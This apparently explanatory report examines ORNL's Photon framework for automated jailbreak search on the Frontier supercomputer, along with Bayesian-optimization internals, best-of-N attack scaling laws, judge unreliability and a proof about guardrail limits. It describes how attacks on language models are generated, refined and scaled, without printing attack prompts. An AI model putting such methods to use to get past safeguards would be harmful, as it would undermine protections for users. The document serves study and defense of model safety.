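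The study is loosely connected to CAISER. *Toward the Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier version of the detection work, with a best recall of 95.45 percent, a year before the center opened. The survey of real attacks also came before the launch, and the 2024 paper credits ORNL and an unnamed intelligence agency's cybersecurity laboratory, not the center. But Sadovnik is a co-author, and ORNL says members of the center presented on polyglots at its early summit. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2025), presented at a major web conference, repeated the main results and added a connection to current AI, since chatbots that accept uploads also have to identify a file's format before they can handle it safely.

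### AI that defends a network

Sean Oesch, a co-author of the polyglot papers, also works on AI that defends computer networks without waiting for a person. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier papers on such defenses that Oesch wrote with Sadovnik and others. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's report on internally funded projects that ended in 2025 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026) describes the latest results from Oesch, Chaulagain and Austria.

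The researchers built a practice network called Cyberwheel and trained defensive agents in it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The agents learned to place decoys, fake machines meant to waste an attacker's time. They could do this on network layouts they had not seen in training, and they still worked when the team moved them from a simplified simulation to a more realistic emulation, which runs virtual machines. In one run, the attacking program went for a decoy instead of the real server.

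The emulation platform can create networks of more than 100,000 virtual nodes, but the report does not state that the agents defended a network that large. It also does not state how often the decoys worked, and one example, as with Lantern's minivan, shows only that a result is possible.

The same report omits the results of another project, in which Begoli, Sadovnik, Hutchins and two colleagues worked on finding weaknesses in AI models at scale. ORNL has classed the results as Controlled Unclassified Information, government information that is not secret but that agencies may not freely release.

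## Testing language models on Frontier with Photon

Photon is the center's program for attacking an AI model with many tests at once. It runs on Frontier and, unlike Lantern, adjusts its attacks automatically. *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) reported its launch on 25 March. Almost everything public about Photon comes from ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*.

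A search begins with a catalog of published attacks. Photon tries them on the target model and records how well each one works. It then refines the most effective ones while still trying attacks unlike any it has used. Many workers (processes that each run their own attacks) do this in parallel and share their results, so each can build on effective attacks the others find. The cycle ends when further attacks no longer degrade the model's performance.

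ORNL does not define "performance". A jailbroken chatbot may answer questions as well as ever, including ones it should refuse, so for jailbreaks ORNL presumably means that the search stops when the attack success rate stops rising. ORNL also does not say how many rounds without improvement Photon allows before stopping.

### DeepHyper

Photon is an adaptation of DeepHyper, an open-source program for tuning neural networks. Before training a network, an engineer has to choose its hyperparameters, such as the number of neurons in each layer. The engineer can only be sure how good a choice is by training the network, which can take hours. Bayesian optimization reduces the number of choices to test. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far and uses it to predict which untried settings are worth testing.

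Egelé, Balaprakash and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe how DeepHyper does this on a supercomputer. Balaprakash works at ORNL. The program draws a large random sample of untried settings and gives each one a score:

score(x) = μ(x) + κ · σ(x)

where:

- x is a setting, meaning one complete set of choices
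- μ(x) is the result that the surrogate predicts for x
- σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction
- κ is a number that determines how much the uncertainty counts

The program tests the setting with the highest score. Suppose the surrogate predicts 30 percent for one setting, with an uncertainty of 5 points, and 20 percent for another, with an uncertainty of 15. If κ is 0, the first setting scores higher, and the program exploits the results it already has. If κ is 1.96, the scores are 39.8 and 49.4, so the program explores the second setting, which might be much better than predicted.

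Each worker has its own value of κ, so some workers mostly exploit while others mostly explore. The values also shrink over time and then return to their starting values, which keeps the search from settling permanently on one region.

In a parallel search, one manager program usually chooses settings for all the workers. This works well with 40 workers, but with 1,920, results come in faster than the manager can process them, and workers that have finished a test have to wait for another. In DeepHyper, each worker chooses its own settings without a manager. It keeps its own surrogate, reads the others' results from shared storage, and starts its next test at once. The search is asynchronous, so no worker waits for the slowest test to finish.

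Egelé and colleagues compared the two designs on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, by tuning a network that predicts how pairs of drugs affect the growth of cancer cells. With 1,920 workers, the decentralized search completed 29,222 tests and the managed one 6,055. Workers were running tests more than 95 percent of the time in the decentralized search and less than 25 percent of the time in the managed one.

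The searches differed less in the quality of the networks they found. The best network from the decentralized search explained 92.1 percent of the variation in the test data. The best from the managed search explained 90.0 percent, which at this scale was no better than the 90.4 percent for settings chosen at random. Egelé and colleagues ran each search only once, so they caution that their results on quality are inconclusive.

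### From accuracy to attack success

Bayesian optimization needs only settings and results, so the same program can search for attacks. The settings become the choice of attack and its options, and the program maximizes the attack success rate instead of the network's accuracy. Lam, Anitescu and Subramanyam (2023) had already used the method to search for attacks on a simulated power grid in *Network Cascade Vulnerability Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*.

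Sending a prompt usually takes much less time than training a network, so workers finish sooner and need new settings more often, which would make a manager an even worse bottleneck. Egelé and colleagues saw this effect when they began stopping unpromising training runs early. With 160 or more workers, the managed search's utilization fell by about half.

The score is also less reliable. A tuning program can compare a network's predictions with known answers, but a person or another program has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. If an automated judge makes mistakes, the search will favor prompts that trigger them, because those prompts count as successes.

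An engineer tuning a network needs only one good setting, but a developer fixing a chatbot needs to know about as many different weaknesses as possible. A search that concentrates on the best attack may return thousands of variations that exploit the same weakness. ORNL says Photon explores the whole range of settings, which would help, but a hyperparameter search can vary only the options someone has defined. ORNL does not say whether Photon can also invent new kinds of attack.

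### The speed figures

ORNL reports that Photon can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour, and that it keeps utilization above 95 percent across 1,920 of Frontier's GPUs.

The second figure may not be a measurement of Photon. It matches the Polaris result exactly, and both descriptions contain the phrase "without loss of computational efficiency". The full production queue on Polaris had 1,920 GPUs, but there is no obvious reason to stop at that number on Frontier. However, Jack Hutchins, an engineer on the project, discusses the 95 percent as an achievement on Frontier, and the team may have repeated the earlier test at the same size. Even if the figure is right, high utilization does not mean that the GPUs are calculating at nearly full speed, because a worker counts as busy while its GPU waits for data.

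ORNL does not say whether the two figures describe the same run. If they do, each GPU handles about 31 prompts an hour, or one every 115 seconds. That would be slow for a small chatbot giving short answers, but a large model needs several GPUs, and judging the replies may need another model. If the target and the judge together used eight GPUs, each group of eight would process a prompt every 14 seconds.

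The 1,920 GPUs are about 5 percent of Frontier's total if ORNL counts each accelerator as one GPU, or 2.6 percent if it counts each as two. At the same rate per GPU, all of Frontier could run about 1.2 million prompts an hour in the first case, or 2.4 million in the second.

ORNL adds that human red teams could need years to get similar results. At one prompt every five minutes, 60,000 prompts would take 5,000 hours, which is 2.5 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. A team of ten would finish in three months. The claim is right for one person matching an hour of Photon's output, but wrong for a team of any size unless Photon runs longer. In a full day at the same rate, Photon would produce 1.44 million prompts, which would take one person 60 years.

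*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic, 2022) was released with a dataset of 38,961 red-team attacks written by people. Photon could produce that many in about 39 minutes, but the number of prompts is a poor measure of their quality. Skilled people can spread a request over several messages and get past defenses that stop nearly all single automated prompts.

### What ORNL has not published

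The announcement does not name the models that Photon attacked, give a success rate for any of them, or explain who or what judged the replies. It gives no measured baseline for its comparison with human red teams or for its claim that running in parallel sets Photon apart from every other known approach. ORNL says Photon offers a route to "rapid remediation" but reports no weakness that a developer fixed as a result. The center's web page adds no results, and there seems to be no public technical paper or talk that supplies them.

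ORNL withholds the results of the internally funded project on AI weaknesses and has not said whether Photon came out of that project. If it did, some Photon results may exist but be restricted.

The missing information about the judge is especially important. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), two automated judges scored the same replies from small open models. One flagged 4.4 percent as harmful and the other 0.3 percent. For an hour of Photon's prompts, those rates would mean either 2,640 or 180 successes. When people checked a sample of replies without knowing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with only 14 percent of the first judge's flags and 79 percent of the second's. They also found harm in 3 percent of the replies that both judges had passed.

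### Whether scale helps

Repeating an attack makes it more likely to work at least once. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. For a whole set of forbidden requests, the growth in successes is harder to predict, because the model is much more likely to comply with some requests than with others. Attacks succeed on the easy requests first, and new successes then become less frequent.

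Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a way to predict the result of a large test from a small one:

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α

S(N) is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, n is the number of attempts in the small test, and α describes how quickly the share of requests without a success shrinks as attempts increase. The tester estimates α from the number of successes on each request. If attacks have succeeded on 80 percent of requests after 100 attempts at each, and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 92 percent after 1,000.

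Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. At Photon's rate, the 15,900 attempts in the smaller test take 16 minutes, and the 159,000 in the full test take 2 hours and 39 minutes. A tester who wants only the success rate can therefore often skip the full test.

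The same study also supports making more attempts. Randomly changing letters in a request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini worked less often on the first attempt than adding specially generated text, but had worked more often by the 15th. If Photon ranks the published attacks after only a few tries, it could abandon one that would have done better with more attempts.

Predictions also become less certain the further they extrapolate, and researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the share of unbroken requests usually falls as a power of the number of attempts, as in the formula above. With added text designed to weaken a model's safeguards, the share fell exponentially for weaker models but still followed the slower power law for a stronger model.

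Biroli tested up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests on two small models and found that the exponent rose from 0.1 to more than 2 as the number of attempts increased, rather than staying fixed. An exponential fall also appeared, but Biroli attributes it to the limited number of requests, since the end of the curve depends only on the hardest request. This does not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli's theory does not cover the kind of optimized text that Halder's team used.

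For the largest numbers of attempts, the formula from Feng and colleagues typically misjudged the share of unbroken requests in Biroli's data by a factor of about 1.7 to 2. Biroli's own formula was off by a factor of about 1.2, but it did not reduce the number of replies needed. Biroli fitted it to 30,000 replies per request (300 to each of 100 versions), more than the 10,000 in the run it predicted. Large runs are still useful for checking such forecasts, and Frontier could do them on much bigger models.

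Large runs do not require Frontier, however. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), the closest published counterpart to Photon, judged about 12 million replies from 15 models, which would take Photon 200 hours at 60,000 prompts an hour. Its program learned by trial and error which of 70 known jailbreaks suited each model. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, this raised the success rate by around 40 percent compared with the jailbreaks that were strongest on average. Photon's hourly rate alone therefore does not support ORNL's description of its scale as "impossible in conventional testing environments."

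Automated testing without a supercomputer also finds failures in leading models, and better strategies can make up for fewer attempts. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had an AI agent rewrite the program that generates attacks instead of only adjusting the prompts. On models the agent had not practiced on, the success rate was 17 points higher than with the best existing method. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training an attacking model with 16 GPUs, less than 1 percent of Photon's 1,920.

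Defenders can also use more computing power. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given strength, the success rate generally fell toward zero as the model did more computing before it answered. Reports of Photon's success rates would therefore need to include how much computing the target model was allowed.

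### When the search finds nothing more

A model may still be unsafe even when Photon can find no further weaknesses in it. In June 2026, NIST publicized a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that it presented as ruling out any guarantee of safety. Vassilev (2025) first released the proof in December, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and published it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* the following May.

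The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. A "checker" here is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. The main theorem is that for any checker of statements about which prompts a policy blocks, there is a true statement it can never verify.

The argument goes as follows:

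1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of some of them.
3. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts the statement for some x, and then outputs that x.
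4. This program can be shorter than n, because writing down the number n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length.
5. If the program ever stopped, a program shorter than n would have output x, and the statement would be false. So it never stops, and the checker never verifies the statement for any x.

Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy, and NIST summarizes the result as showing that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust. Both claims go further than the theorem. The unverifiable statement is about the length of the programs that can produce a blocked prompt, and a checker that fails to verify it can still block the prompt. A system that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would have finite guardrails and no jailbreaks. To show that every useful system has a jailbreak, the proof would also need to establish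 what a useful system must allow.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is finite, but he points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test them all. For Photon, this practical limit matters more than the theorem. Neither version estimates how many jailbreaks a system has or how much effort it would take to find one.

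A search that finds no weaknesses can still set an upper limit on risk if its prompts are drawn at random from a fixed set. If none of 60,000 such prompts succeeded, a tester could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate for that set was below 1 in 20,000. At that rate, an attacker making 20,000 attempts would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Photon chooses each test based on earlier ones, so this limit does not apply directly to its results. The University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* criticizes red-team benchmarks for giving a single score without confidence bounds on the worst conversations. A report that Photon had stopped finding weaknesses would also lack those bounds.

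Vassilev recommends red teaming constantly, updating the safeguards whenever testers find a new jailbreak, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. NIST says the aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Photon could help measure that cost if its operators recorded how many prompts and GPU-hours it needed to find a new jailbreak after each update.
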